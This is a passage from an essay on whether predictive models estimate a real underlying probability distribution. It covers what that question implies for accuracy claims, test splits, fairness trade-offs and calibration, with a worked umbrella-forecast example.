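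But it is hard to ask questions about the future without going beyond the units that exist. In Gregoire's example, a forester wants to know whether a method of harvesting and preparing a site warms the soil. Stands treated the same way will differ in average temperature, so the forester wants the average for the treatment, not for any one stand. *Process, Population, and Sample* (2022) goes further and counts hypothetical individuals as part of the population. When researchers compare two medical treatments, the population consists of all the women who would receive one and all who would receive the other, and it contains no actual women. The paper treats the real units that a process has produced as only a sample, as Deming treated a census.

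Höltgen and Williamson could answer that future cases also form a finite set, such as the forester's next 50 stands or the hospital's next 10,000 patients, and that nobody will act on anything beyond it. This is right, but a planner often doesn't know which of several possible sets will arrive. A distribution describes that uncertainty compactly, just as a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain describes uncertainty about a single day.

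### What each view would change

Much of the arithmetic would stay the same, because sampling from the urn gives the same margin of error for a separate set of cases as sampling from the distribution does. If Höltgen and Williamson are right, however, a company advertising its model's accuracy has to say which future cases it means, from which places and years, and why its test cases should be typical of them, rather than present long-run accuracy as a fact about the model. A random split would then be less informative than a test on later years, since the past is never a random sample of past and future cases.

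Developers would also have to defend more of their choices if there were no true distribution. When Austria's public employment service was criticised for its model for allocating job training, it replied that the model followed people's real chances on the labour market as far as possible. If there are no such chances, a low average error does not justify the attributes, the years of data or the loss function that the service chose. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) compared models trained with and without a protected attribute on three large datasets. Leaving the attribute out cut a measure of unequal treatment between groups by 15 to 80 per cent and hardly affected accuracy. Without a true distribution, neither model is closer to the truth, and developers have to justify using the one that treats groups less equally.

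Probabilities would still be useful, but they would describe sets of predictions. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 1 and being caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 3. Carrying the umbrella is then better when the forecast is above 25 per cent. Suppose also that, over 100 days, the forecast is 50 per cent on 40 days and 10 per cent on the other 60. If the forecasts are calibrated on both groups of days, it rains on 20 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, and the total loss is $20 + 18 = 38$. Always carrying an umbrella would give a loss of 74, and never carrying one a loss of 78. This calculation requires only that the forecasts match how often it rains in each group, so it doesn't assume that any single day has a true chance of rain.

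If the defenders of a real distribution are right, there is one best prediction for each combination of attributes, and developers could use it for every task that depends on that outcome, whatever the loss function. Disagreement between equally accurate models would be a sign of too little data or too restricted a set of models, and would shrink as developers collected more data and considered more models. Changing the best predictor to make it fairer would generally reduce its accuracy, although models in use may be far enough from the best to become both fairer and more accurate.

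The two views thus differ over whether good models' predictions for the same person would converge with enough data from one period. A casino can spin a roulette wheel as often as necessary to collect enough data, but for a borrower described by dozens of attributes, there are far too few comparable people for the predictions to converge.
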